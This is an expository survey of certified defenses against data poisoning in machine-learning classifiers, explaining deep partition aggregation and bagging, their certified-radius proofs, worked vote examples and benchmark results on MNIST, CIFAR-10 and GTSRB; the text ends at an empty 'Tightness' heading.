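# Partition and bagging-based certified defenses against data poisoning

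## What a certificate against data poisoning promises

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, removes or alters a machine learning model's training samples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. A certified defense is a training method that yields a number for a given input, with a proof that poisoning that many samples or fewer could not have changed the model's prediction on that input.

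Partition and bagging defenses train many models, each on a small subset of the training data, and return the class that most of the models choose. A poisoned sample can influence only the models whose subsets it enters or leaves, so a few poisoned samples provably cannot overturn a large majority. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call this the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. The drawback is lower accuracy, since a model trained on a small part of the data usually predicts worse than one trained on all of it.

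### The attacker

A spam filter that learns from its users' reports is an easy target. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, describe an attacker who flags legitimate emails as spam and marks spam as harmless until the filter lets a particular email through. An attacker needs only a user account to get malicious data into such a system, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*.

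A label-flipping attack changes only the labels of existing samples. Other attackers add samples or change the content of existing ones, sometimes so slightly that the label still looks right. The proofs assume an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm, because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

Some attackers want to lower the model's overall accuracy, and others want it to misclassify one chosen input. Both can do this by poisoning the training data, without changing the input itself. In a backdoor attack, they also change the input. The poisoned samples teach the model to associate a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, with some class, and the attacker later adds the patch to any image the model should misclassify. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026)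 defines backdoors as attacks in which the misclassification appears only when the trigger is present.

Vote-based certificates cover the poisoned training data in a backdoor attack, but not the patch added to the test input. They compare the predictions that different training sets produce for one fixed input. If that input is an image with the patch already on it, the certificate still guarantees that a limited number of poisoned samples did not change the prediction. It does not guarantee that adding the patch to a clean image leaves the prediction unchanged, and the patch might fool even a model trained on clean data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that partitioning approaches cannot reason about backdoor attacks, which is true of the attack as a whole but too strong a claim about the training data alone. Rose and Oprea cover both parts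 together. Their attacker has separate limits on the number of corrupted training samples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input, but may not insert or delete samples.

### Measuring the size of an attack

The symmetric difference of the clean training set *T* and the poisoned training set *U*, written *T* ⊖ *U*, contains every sample that is in exactly one of the two sets. Its size, |*T* ⊖ *U*|, is the smallest number of insertions and removals that turn *T* into *U*. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which introduced the partition defense, measures the attacker's budget this way.

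Under this measure, altering a sample counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the original and inserting the altered version. If an attacker changes d into d\* in the training set {a, b, c, d}, the poisoned set is {a, b, c, d\*}, and the symmetric difference between the two sets is {d, d\*}. Flipping a label also counts as two changes, because a sample here means an image together with its label.

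Other papers count differently, so their numbers are easy to misread. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, take the size of the larger set minus the number of samples the two sets share, which in the example gives 4 − 3 = 1. A guarantee against an attack of size 100 therefore covers 100 insertions or 50 alterations in Levine and Feizi's measure, and 100 of either in Jia, Cao and Gong's. Work on label flipping usually counts each flipped label as one. Some later defenses instead measure how long the attacker was active.

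### From votes to a certified radius

The base learner is the training procedure that the defense applies to each subset of the data. Each run produces a base model, which casts one vote on every input. The vote margin is the number of votes for the winning class minus the number for the runner-up.

Suppose 100 base models vote on an email, 70 for "spam" and 30 for "legitimate", a margin of 40. If every training sample goes to exactly one base model, inserting or removing one sample can switch at most one vote. Each switch from "spam" to "legitimate" reduces the margin by two. After 19 switches the count is 51 to 49 and the prediction is still "spam", but a twentieth makes a tie. The certified radius, the largest attack size at which the proof guarantees an unchanged prediction, is therefore 19, or 20 if the tie-breaking rule favours "spam".

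This calculation does not depend on what the poisoned samples look like. It assumes the attacker fully controls every base model that a poisoned sample reaches, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Jia, Cao and Gong note that strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind, have often broken defenses that lack a proof.

Researchers evaluate a whole classifier by its clean accuracy and its certified fraction. Clean accuracy is its accuracy when trained on unpoisoned data. The certified fraction at attack size *s* is the share of test samples that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *s*. It equals clean accuracy at *s* = 0 and never rises as *s* grows. The definition requires correct classification because a filter that labels every email as spam has an unlimited radius but is useless. Many papers, including Levine and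 Feizi's, call this fraction certified accuracy.

### What the guarantee covers

Let *g*(*T*, *x*) be the class that the ensemble predicts for input *x* after training on *T*, and let *r*(*x*) be the certified radius. The certificate states that

*g*(*U*, *x*) = *g*(*T*, *x*) for every training set *U* with |*T* ⊖ *U*| ≤ *r*(*x*).

This certificate is pointwise. It applies to a single input, and different inputs have different radii. It also treats each input as if the attacker used the entire budget against it.

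The equation means only that two predictions agree, not that either is correct. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Rosenfeld gives loan and parole decisions as examples of where this guarantee is useful. The person concerned wants to know that nobody tampered with the data to force the outcome, and a certificate can give that assurance even when the decision is a bad one.

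The radius is a lower bound on the attack size needed to change the prediction, so attacks larger than the radius may still fail. Jia, Cao and Gong prove that their radius for bagging is tight, meaning that no larger one can be certified without assumptions about the base learner. They show that for any larger attack there is some base learner, consistent with the known bounds on the vote, for which the attack would change the outcome or force a tie. That base learner is a worst case, and a real neural network may be much harder to attack. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) provides evidence that this gap matters. It uses information from inside the base models, where earlier certificates used only their votes, and obtains significantly tighter certificates for very wide networks under label flipping.

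The proof holds even if the training data is already poisoned, which matters because defenders rarely know whether their data is clean. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, note that the symmetric difference is the same in both directions, so turning the clean set into the poisoned one takes as many steps as turning it back. A defender can therefore train on possibly poisoned data and compute the radius from the resulting votes. If the radius is 19 and the attacker poisoned at most 19 samples, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have made the same prediction. If an attack did change the prediction, the computed radius must be smaller than the number of samples poisoned. The defender still has to judge how many samples an attacker could have reached, which the certificate can't be used to estimate.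 An attacker can also reduce the vote margin without flipping the prediction, so certified fractions measured on clean benchmarks may be higher than those of a deployed system.

### Guarantees on average accuracy

Before 2020, "certified defense" usually meant a different guarantee, such as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's bound on a classifier's average loss over the whole test distribution. In their setting, the defender discards outliers, for example points far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest. The attacker may add points but not change existing ones. With enough data, the loss on test inputs is close to the loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so including the losses on poisoned points can only raise the total. The training loss on everything that survives the filter is therefore an approximate upper bound on the test loss, and an optimisation procedure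 finds the poisoned points that make this bound as large as possible.

The result assumes that training and test error are close, and that discarding outliers does not much change what the model learns from the clean data. For a defender who knows the true class centres, the paper gives upper bounds on test error of 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish, with 30% poisoned data added. On IMDB film reviews, the paper's attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% added. When the defender had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, as any real defender must, 30% poison raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%.

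A bound on the overall error rate doesn't protect any particular input. An error rate of 7% over 10,000 emails allows 700 mistakes, and the attacker may care about only one of them. Pointwise certificates apply to individual inputs, and they require no assumptions about where the training data or the test input came from. They don't guarantee accuracy on unseen inputs, though the certified fraction on a test set gives some indication of it.

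*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) bounds a different kind of average, taken over the randomness of training. A learner is ε-differentially private if changing one training item changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu give the attacker a non-negative score to minimize, and show that changing *r* items cannot push the expected score below *e*^(−*r*ε) times its original value. With ε = 0.1, halving the expected score takes at least seven changed items. The bound limits the attacker's average success but does not guarantee that any particular prediction stays the same.

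The same ensemble can also score differently under the two views. Wang, Levine and Feizi imagine a test set of two images and an attacker with the budget to flip either prediction but not both. The certified fraction is 0%, yet no single attack can bring accuracy below 50%. They use the term "certified accuracy" only for the second number. In their experiments with an attack size of one, the two numbers differed by less than one percentage point. The gap can be larger with larger budgets. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes collective certificates, which bound how many predictions a single attack can change across the test set.

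### From experiments to proofs

Voting was proposed as a defense against poisoning before it was proven to work. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, argued that poisoned samples are a kind of outlier and that bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data, reduces the influence of outliers. Their preliminary results on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detector were promising, but did not guarantee protection against attacks outside the experiment.

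Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues supplied the first pointwise certificate in early 2020, for label flips only. They adapted randomized smoothing, a technique that had protected classifiers against small changes to test inputs by averaging predictions over random noise. Their noise goes into the training labels. Imagine training a two-class classifier over and over, each time flipping every label with probability *q*, and letting the results vote. If the winning class gets a share *p* of the votes, a simple version of their bound guarantees the prediction against *r* flipped labels as long as

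*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / [2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))].

With *q* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.99, the guarantee covers 19 flipped labels. Training thousands of networks on noisy labels would have taken far too much computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier on ready-made features, which let them bound the vote with a formula instead of sampling. On ones and sevens, the method had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, against 99.1% for an undefended classifier. Rosenfeld reports that flipping 4% of the labels made an undefended network worse than random guessing, while the certified classifier kept a guaranteed accuracy of 75%.

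An attacker can change more than labels. A contemporary method smoothed over the pixels of the training images, but Levine and Feizi report that its largest certificate for ones and sevens covered a total distortion of only two pixels across all 13,007 training images. Later in 2020, Levine and Feizi published a general certificate for disjoint partitions, and Jia, Cao and Gong published one for bagging. Both cover insertions, removals and alterations, and both work with deep networks.

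### The three benchmark datasets

Most experiments on these defenses use the same three collections of small images. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains handwritten digits of uniform size, centred in the frame. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and is considerably harder to classify than MNIST. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which they extracted from about ten hours of video filmed from a moving car.

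| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Training images per class in one of 50 equal partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | about 120 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | about 18 |

The last column shows how little data each partition gets, even with a modest 50 partitions. For GTSRB the figure is an average over classes of very unequal size, so the rarest signs have even fewer images. The GTSRB images are also less varied than their number suggests, because each physical sign contributes 30 frames from a single drive past it.

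## Deep partition aggregation: disjoint subsets and a majority vote

Deep partition aggregation splits the training set into *k* disjoint subsets, trains one base model on each, and returns the class with the most votes. Levine and Feizi released it in 2020, and several later defenses change only one of its steps. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses it as the representative method to study how voting defenses would perform in practice.

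### The algorithm

The defender chooses a base learner, a number of partitions *k*, and a hash function *h* that turns any training sample into a whole number. The rest is mechanical:

1. Compute *h*(*t*) for every training sample *t*, divide it by *k*, and put the sample in the partition whose number equals the remainder.
2. Train one base model on each partition, with no access to the other partitions.
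3. For an input *x*, collect one vote from each base model and let *n*(*c*) be the number of votes for class *c*.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one that comes first in the dataset's fixed numbering of classes.

For images, Levine and Feizi's hash is the sum of all pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, so the sum can be as high as 783,360. With *k* = 50, an image whose pixels add up to 371,218 goes to partition 18, the remainder after dividing by 50. Because the range of sums is so much larger than *k*, the remainders are spread roughly evenly.

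The base models are combined only by voting, so even a completely corrupted one contributes only one vote. Federated averaging, a method for training across many computers, also gives each model its own data, but it repeatedly averages the models' internal weights. Levine and Feizi point out that a guarantee would be hard to derive for this method, because a deep network's predictions depend on its weights in a highly non-linear way.

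### The theorem and its proof

Let *c* be the class that the ensemble returns for input *x* after training on *T*. Levine and Feizi's certified radius is

*r*(*x*) = ⌊ ( *n*(*c*) − max [ *n*(*c*′) + **1**(*c*′ < *c*) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where the maximum runs over all classes *c*′ other than *c*, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term **1**(*c*′ < *c*) is 1 if *c*′ comes before *c* in the class numbering and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which *c* loses to earlier classes and wins against later ones. The theorem states that if |*T* ⊖ *U*| ≤ *r*(*x*), the ensemble trained on *U* also returns *c*.

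To prove this, we compare the partitions of *T* with those of *U*, writing *r* for *r*(*x*). The hash depends only on the sample, so a sample in both training sets is assigned to the same partition in each. A partition can therefore differ only if it contains a sample from *T* ⊖ *U*. There are at most *r* such samples, so at most *r* partitions differ.

Training is deterministic, so identical partitions produce identical base models, which cast identical votes. At most *r* votes can change. In the worst case, all *r* move from *c* to the same rival *c*′, which shrinks the margin between them by 2*r*. By the definition of the radius, the original margin was at least 2*r* + **1**(*c*′ < *c*). The remaining margin is therefore at least 1 if *c*′ would win a tie with *c*, and at least 0 if it would lose one, so *c* still wins.

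The proof assumes only that the base learner is deterministic, so it has to allow for a poisoned sample changing the vote of any base model trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces this worst case, for flipped labels, with the number of flips that each base model can withstand.

A unanimous vote gives the largest possible margin, *k*, so the radius cannot exceed *k*/2, and certifying against 500 poisoned samples requires at least 1,000 base models. Wang and colleagues write the theorem in terms of vote shares, where one inserted or removed sample lowers the margin by at most 2/*k*. Ten times as many partitions would therefore give about ten times the radius if the shares stayed the same, but they change because each base model learns from a tenth as much data.

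The theorem also does not guarantee a wide margin. If the votes split evenly, the radius is zero. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, prove a result about when the margin is reliable. They assume a problem that some learner can solve to any desired accuracy given enough clean samples, and an attacker who replaces *b* of the *N* training samples. In the simplest version of their argument, the attacker cannot change the order of the samples, and the defender splits them into √(*bN*) blocks. Each base model then trains on √(*N*/*b*) samples, and the attacker can affect at most a fraction √(*b*/*N*) of the models.

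With a million samples and 100 replacements, that makes 10,000 base models trained on 100 samples each, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the models. If *b* grows more slowly than *N*, then as the dataset grows, the number of samples per model rises, the corrupted fraction falls, and nearly every prediction ends up both correct and certified. Gao and colleagues show that if *b* is a constant fraction of the data, however small, then on some learnable problems an attacker can make any such learner fail almost everywhere.

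### Fifty votes on one image

Suppose a defender splits CIFAR-10 into 50 partitions, and the base models vote on a photograph as follows.

| Class | Cat | Dog | Frog | Deer | Bird | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 32 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ensemble returns "cat". The runner-up is "dog", which comes after "cat" in CIFAR-10's numbering, so the tie term is 0 and the radius is ⌊(32 − 11)/2⌋ = 10. After ten votes switch from cat to dog, the count is 22 to 21 and the prediction holds. An eleventh switch would make it 21 to 22 and change the prediction to dog. Any other class would need more switched votes to win. Frog, for example, would need 15.

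The certificate covers 10 insertions or removals in any mixture. It covers only 5 altered samples, because the old and new versions of a sample may belong to different partitions and so affect two base models. The pixel sum ignores the label, so an image with a flipped label stays in its partition and affects only one base model. Ten flipped labels therefore change at most ten votes and cannot change the prediction, even though they amount to a symmetric difference of 20. Levine and Feizi developed a separate variant for label flips that builds on this.

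Here the margin is odd, so the tie rule makes no difference. If one of the dog votes had gone to frog, cat would lead dog 32 to 10, and eleven switches would tie them at 21. Cat wins a tie against dog, so the radius would be 11. If the ten votes had been for bird, which comes before cat and would win the tie, the radius would be 10.

Gao and colleagues use a simpler certificate that measures how far the winner is above half of all votes, rather than above the runner-up. For this photograph, it would guarantee the prediction only up to six changed votes, because it does not account for the remaining votes being split among five classes.

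### What the hash may depend on

The first step of the proof fails if one sample can affect which partition another is assigned to. For example, if a defender cuts the training file into consecutive blocks of two, samples a, b, c, d, e and f form the partitions {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}. An attacker who inserts z at the front turns them into {z, a}, {b, c} and {d, e}, with f left over. This one insertion changes every partition, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Gao and colleagues can use blocks only against an attacker who cannot change the order of the samples. Against any other attacker, they use a hash computed from each sample individually.

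Levine and Feizi require that a sample stay in the same partition when other samples are poisoned, reordered, added or removed. This rules out sorting the samples and cutting the list into blocks, because an added all-black image would go to the front and shift every sample behind it. It also rules out assigning samples according to how full the partitions are. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, relax the requirement slightly by letting the hash also use data that the attacker is known to be unable to change.

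Hashing produces partitions of unequal size, which slightly hurts accuracy. Extra samples help a base model less as its partition grows, so the gains from larger partitions don't make up for the losses from smaller ones. Levine and Feizi measured the effect in their label-flip variant, where the images are trustworthy, so the defender can safely sort them and divide them equally. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, equal sizes raised the average accuracy of the base models from 55.0% to 57.7%. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

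Duplicates can make the imbalance worse, because identical samples have identical hashes and all end up in one partition. Gao and colleagues therefore hash each sample together with a running count of its copies. If a dataset contains the same email three times, the copies are numbered one, two and three and can go to different partitions. An attacker who adds a fourth copy changes only the partition that receives it.

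### Making training repeatable

The second step of the proof requires an untouched partition to yield the same vote whether or not the attacker poisoned the others. Neural network training doesn't normally guarantee this, because it starts from random weights, processes the samples in random order, and often crops the images at random.

To remove these sources of variation, Levine and Feizi sort the images within each partition by pixel values and then by label, so the order in which the samples arrived has no effect. They also fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random choices.

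Partition *i* gets seed *i*. The theorem would also hold with a single seed for all partitions, but the base models would then be more likely to fail on the same images. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, clean accuracy was 95.9% with separate seeds and 95.3% with a shared seed. Levine and Feizi suspect that random cropping is the cause, because with so few images per model, applying the same sequence of crops in every partition may introduce a systematic bias.

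On a graphics processor (GPU), fixing the seed may not be enough to make training reproducible. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the terms. A GPU adds many terms in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes deep learning as sometimes extremely sensitive to such rounding differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing one bit in the initial weights led to a vastly different trained model.

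Software settings can fix the order of operations, but only within one type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), two types of GPU can produce models with similar accuracy that disagree on many individual inputs. A pointwise certificate is therefore strictly valid only if the real training run and the imagined clean one use the same hardware, software and deterministic settings. An attacker probably can't exploit rounding errors in practice, but the theorem doesn't account for them.

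### Statistics computed on the whole dataset

A more ordinary mistake can void the certificate. Before training, programmers usually normalize images by subtracting the training set's average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If they compute these statistics on the whole dataset, every base model depends on every sample. Inserting one image then shifts the average, which changes the input to all *k* training runs and potentially all *k* votes. One image among 50,000 moves the average by at most 1/50,000 of the pixel range, but the proof holds only if the models trained on unpoisoned subsets stay identical. The one-bit experiment suggests that even tiny differences can grow during training.

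Levine and Feizi found this error in the code they adopted for their base models. That code trained networks on small subsets of the data but normalized the subsets with constants from the full training set, which was harmless for its original purpose. Levine and Feizi corrected the error by computing the constants separately for each partition. Constants chosen without looking at the training data would also work.

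The same reasoning applies to anything else the defender learns from the pooled data, such as a filter that discards outliers, a vocabulary built from all the documents, or a learning rate tuned on the full training set. Operations that process each sample independently are safe, so Levine and Feizi could resize every GTSRB image, originally between 15 by 15 and 250 by 250 pixels, to 48 by 48 without weakening the guarantee.

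### An attacker who knows the hash

The pixel sum is easy to manipulate. Raising one colour value of one pixel by one moves an image to the next partition, and the change is too small to notice. A hash that scrambles its input more, such as the MD5 hash Gosch and colleagues use, is little harder to manipulate, because an attacker can make small random changes to a sample until it falls in the partition they want. With 50 partitions, this takes about 50 attempts.

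For the photograph of the cat, such an attacker would aim eleven poisoned samples at eleven different partitions whose models vote "cat", and would succeed if all eleven models switched to "dog". The certificate allows for this, since the radius is 10 and the proof assumes that every poisoned sample reaches a different base model and takes a vote from the winner. Other ways of using the hash are worse for the attacker, because two samples in the same partition affect only one vote, and a sample aimed at a model that already votes "dog" gains nothing.

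Keeping the hash secret would make a real attack harder. If eleven samples landed in random partitions, the chance that they would hit eleven different cat-voting models would be about one in a thousand. The certified radius does not include this extra protection. Gao and colleagues pick their hash with a random key and prove that their certificates hold even when the attacker knows the key.

### The debt to randomized ablation

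Levine and Feizi adapted the method from their earlier defense against attacks on test inputs. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), the attacker can change a few pixels of an image before a trained model classifies it. The defender makes many copies of the image, keeps a small random selection of pixels in each, and replaces the others with a blank value. The model classifies every copy, and a majority vote determines the prediction. A changed pixel can affect only the copies that keep it.

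Blanking out pixels lets the model distinguish missing pixels from real ones, which it could not do in a concurrent defense that replaced pixels with random values. This made the certificates larger. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the median certificate rose from one pixel to 16.

This becomes a defense against poisoning when training samples take the place of pixels. Each base model ignores most of the training set and learns from the rest. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already done something similar for label flips alone, by treating the whole training procedure as a function whose input includes the training set.

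A direct translation would independently draw a random subset for each base model. The certificate would then depend on the vote shares over all possible subsets, which the defender can only estimate from a sample of trained models. Each additional vote in that sample requires training another model, whereas for ablated images it only requires running the same model again. With disjoint partitions, the *k* models are the whole ensemble, so the defender can count their votes exactly.

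The price for this is small. Levine and Feizi compare the two schemes for a training set of 60,000 samples, with 50 labels per base model and 200 flipped labels. Under random subsets, the chance that a base model sees at least one flipped label is

1 − C(59,800, 50) / C(60,000, 50) ≈ 0.154,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Disjoint subsets give 1,200 partitions, and in the worst case the 200 flips all land in different ones, which corrupts 200/1,200 ≈ 0.167 of the models. The winner's lead has to be twice the corrupted share, so it must be about 33% of the votes instead of 31%. The two figures are close because 200 random flips would rarely fall into the same partition anyway. The estimation error that random subsets bring with them could easily cost more than two percentage points.

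### The results of 2020

Levine and Feizi had no earlier certified defense against general poisoning to compare with, so their figures became the baseline for later work. For each dataset, the table shows the number of partitions that gave the best median result. The median is the attack size, counting both insertions and removals, at which the certified fraction is one half.

| Dataset | Partitions | Average images per partition | Attack size certified for half the test images | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Average accuracy of one base model |
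|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |

For more than half of the MNIST test digits, an attacker who inserts 500 training images of any kind, nearly 1% of the training set, provably cannot change the prediction. Each base model was trained on about two examples of each digit and was wrong half the time. The errors were spread over the nine other digits, so the correct digit usually still got far more votes than any other.

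On CIFAR-10, by contrast, nine insertions are only 0.018% of the training set, and nine insertions or removals cover only four altered images. The base models had fifty times as much data as those for MNIST, yet the vote raised their accuracy by only 14 percentage points, which suggests they tended to fail on the same images.

Training took modest computation. The 50 base models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total on a single GPU, and the 3,000 models for MNIST took about 13 and a half hours. The models don't depend on one another, so a defender with more GPUs can train them in parallel.

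Better base learners have since improved on these numbers with no change to the theorem. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, trained the base learners on more varied distortions of the same images. This roughly doubled the attack size the method tolerates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB, at similar accuracy. In 2026, Gosch and colleagues still counted partitioning and voting among the most effective ways to certify image classifiers against poisoning.

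## Bagging: random subsamples and a probabilistic certificate

Levine and Feizi chose disjoint partitions so that they could count every vote. In the same year, Jia and colleagues instead trained each base model on a random subsample of the whole training set. This is bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s, and they contributed a proof that it already resists poisoning.

The defender draws *m* samples at random with replacement from a training set of *n* and trains a base model on them. Doing this *N* times gives *N* models, which vote as before. For a given input, let *p*₁ be the probability that a model trained on a fresh subsample votes for the winning class, *p*₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up, and Δ = *p*₁ − *p*₂ the gap.

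The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that always returns the most probable class. Running this classifier exactly would require training a model on each of the *n*^*m* possible subsamples, so the defender estimates the probabilities from the vote shares of the *N* trained models.

The base learner may be random too. Random starting weights and GPU rounding differences become part of the probability, so bagging does not need the repeatable training that deep partition aggregation depends on.

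The subsamples have to be small. With bagging's conventional choice of *m* = *n*, any given sample appears in about 63% of the subsamples, so a single altered sample could decide the vote.

*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) covers other ways of drawing subsamples. In binomial selection, each training sample enters a subsample independently with a fixed probability, so the subsample's size varies. Wang and colleagues later called the same classifier infinite aggregation. The choice of scheme makes little difference at realistic sizes. With *n* = 50,000 and an average of 1,000 samples per model, the probability that a subsample contains none of 11 particular samples is 80.1% under binomial selection and 80.2% when drawing with replacement.

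### The chance of avoiding the poison

In the simplest case, the attacker alters *r* of the *n* training samples and leaves the size of the training set unchanged. A random draw avoids the altered samples with probability 1 − *r*/*n*, so a subsample of *m* draws avoids them all with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*m*.

Subsamples without an altered sample are as likely after the attack as before it, and they produce the same votes. The certificate assumes that the attacker controls all the others. In the worst case, every one of those voted for the winner before the attack and votes for the runner-up after it, which costs the winner twice their share. The prediction therefore holds as long as

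Δ > 2 [1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*m*].

Rose and Oprea derived the same condition in 2026 from a much more general framework. It also applies to disjoint partitions if we imagine picking one at random, because the chance of picking a corrupted partition is then at most *r*/*k*.

### The worst case when the size changes

Insertions and removals are harder to analyse because they change the size of the training set, and with it the probability of every subsample. Let *n*′ be the size of the poisoned set and *n*₀ the number of samples that the two sets share. Jia and colleagues sort the possible subsamples into three groups:

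- Subsamples with at least one sample that the attacker removed. These can only come from the clean set.
- Subsamples with at least one sample that the attacker inserted. These can only come from the poisoned set.
- Subsamples made up entirely of shared samples. Each has probability 1/*n*^*m* before the attack and 1/*n*′^*m* after it.

An altered sample counts as one removal and one insertion here. The defender knows that the subsamples that vote for the winning label have total probability *p*₁ under the clean set, but not which subsamples they are. The certificate depends on how small their total probability could be under the poisoned set.

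The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to test a statistical hypothesis, settles this. The minimum occurs when the winner's votes come first from the subsamples whose probability falls most. Those are the ones containing a removed sample, which become impossible. Only what is left of *p*₁ comes from shared subsamples, so after the attack the winner's probability is at least

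(*n*/*n*′)^*m* [*p*₁ − 1 + (*n*₀/*n*)^*m*].

For the runner-up, the lemma gives a maximum. The worst base learner votes for the runner-up on every subsample containing an inserted sample, and the runner-up also keeps its original votes among the shared subsamples. Its probability is then at most

1 − (*n*₀/*n*′)^*m* + (*n*/*n*′)^*m* *p*₂.

The winner still wins if the first quantity is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (*n*′/*n*)^*m* and rearranging gives the general condition

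Δ > 1 + (*n*′/*n*)^*m* − 2(*n*₀/*n*)^*m*.

The full theorem also has two correction terms, because every probability here is a multiple of 1/*n*^*m*. These terms are negligible for realistic *n* and *m*.

### Alterations, removals and insertions

If the attacker can do only one of the three, the condition becomes a formula for the certified radius. The table applies each formula to the cat photograph from the previous section, where 32 of 50 models (64%) voted "cat" and 11 (22%) voted "dog", a gap of 0.42. The example assumes that bagging with *m* = 1,000 on CIFAR-10 produces the same vote shares, which is reasonable because each partition also held about 1,000 images.

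| Attack | The certified radius is the largest whole number below | Value in the example | Radius with bagging | Radius with 50 disjoint partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations only | *n* [1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/*m*)] | 11.78 | 11 | 5 |
| Removals only | *n* [1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/*m*)] | 27.23 | 27 | 10 |
| Insertions only | *n* [(1 + Δ)^(1/*m*) − 1] | 17.54 | 17 | 10 |

In this example, an attacker who can mix all three does best by altering samples. The radius against unrestricted attacks is therefore also 11, if each alteration counts as one change, as it does in Jia and colleagues' measure. In their experiments, the curves for alterations and for unrestricted attacks also coincide.

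### Why bagging tolerates more insertions

An inserted sample enters the training data of about 2% of the base models under either defense. With disjoint partitions, it enters the data of one model in 50, and the proof has to cover the case where that model's vote changes from "cat" to "dog", which shrinks the gap between the two classes' vote shares by four percentage points.

With bagging, the affected 2% are a random selection of the models. Without the insertion, they would have voted like the others, 64% for cat and 22% for dog. If they all vote "dog" now, the gap shrinks by 2% × (1 + 0.42), or about 2.8 points. The insertion doesn't change the votes of models that would have chosen "dog" anyway.

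After 17 insertions, 28.8% of the subsamples contain at least one poisoned sample. Among models trained on the other 71.2%, "cat" leads by 42% of their votes, or 29.9 percentage points of the total vote. Even if every poisoned model votes "dog", "cat" wins by about one point. An eighteenth insertion would be enough to reverse the result.

This argument fails for alterations, because the attacker chooses which existing samples to overwrite. The models trained on those samples may all have voted for cat, which can't be ruled out from the vote totals. Bagging still certifies 11 alterations, while disjoint partitions certify 5, mainly because an altered image can have a new hash and so affect two partitions. Where a sample can't change partition, as with flipped labels under the pixel-sum hash, disjoint partitions certify 10. Bagging certifies one more because some subsamples contain several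 of the 11 altered samples, which together affect 19.8% of the models rather than the 22% they would affect without overlap.

The radius for removals matters because the defender usually starts from the possibly poisoned set. If the attacker only inserted samples, the clean set is that set with some samples removed, so the formula for removals applies. Suppose the 0.42 gap came from a poisoned set of 50,000 images, 27 of them inserted. About 41.7% of the subsamples would contain at least one inserted image. Even if all of these voted "cat" because of the poison, "cat" would still lead among the clean subsamples, with 22.3% of all subsamples against 22% for the runner-up. With disjoint partitions, insertions and removals have the same effect on the certificate, since each changes at most one partition.

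### Tightness

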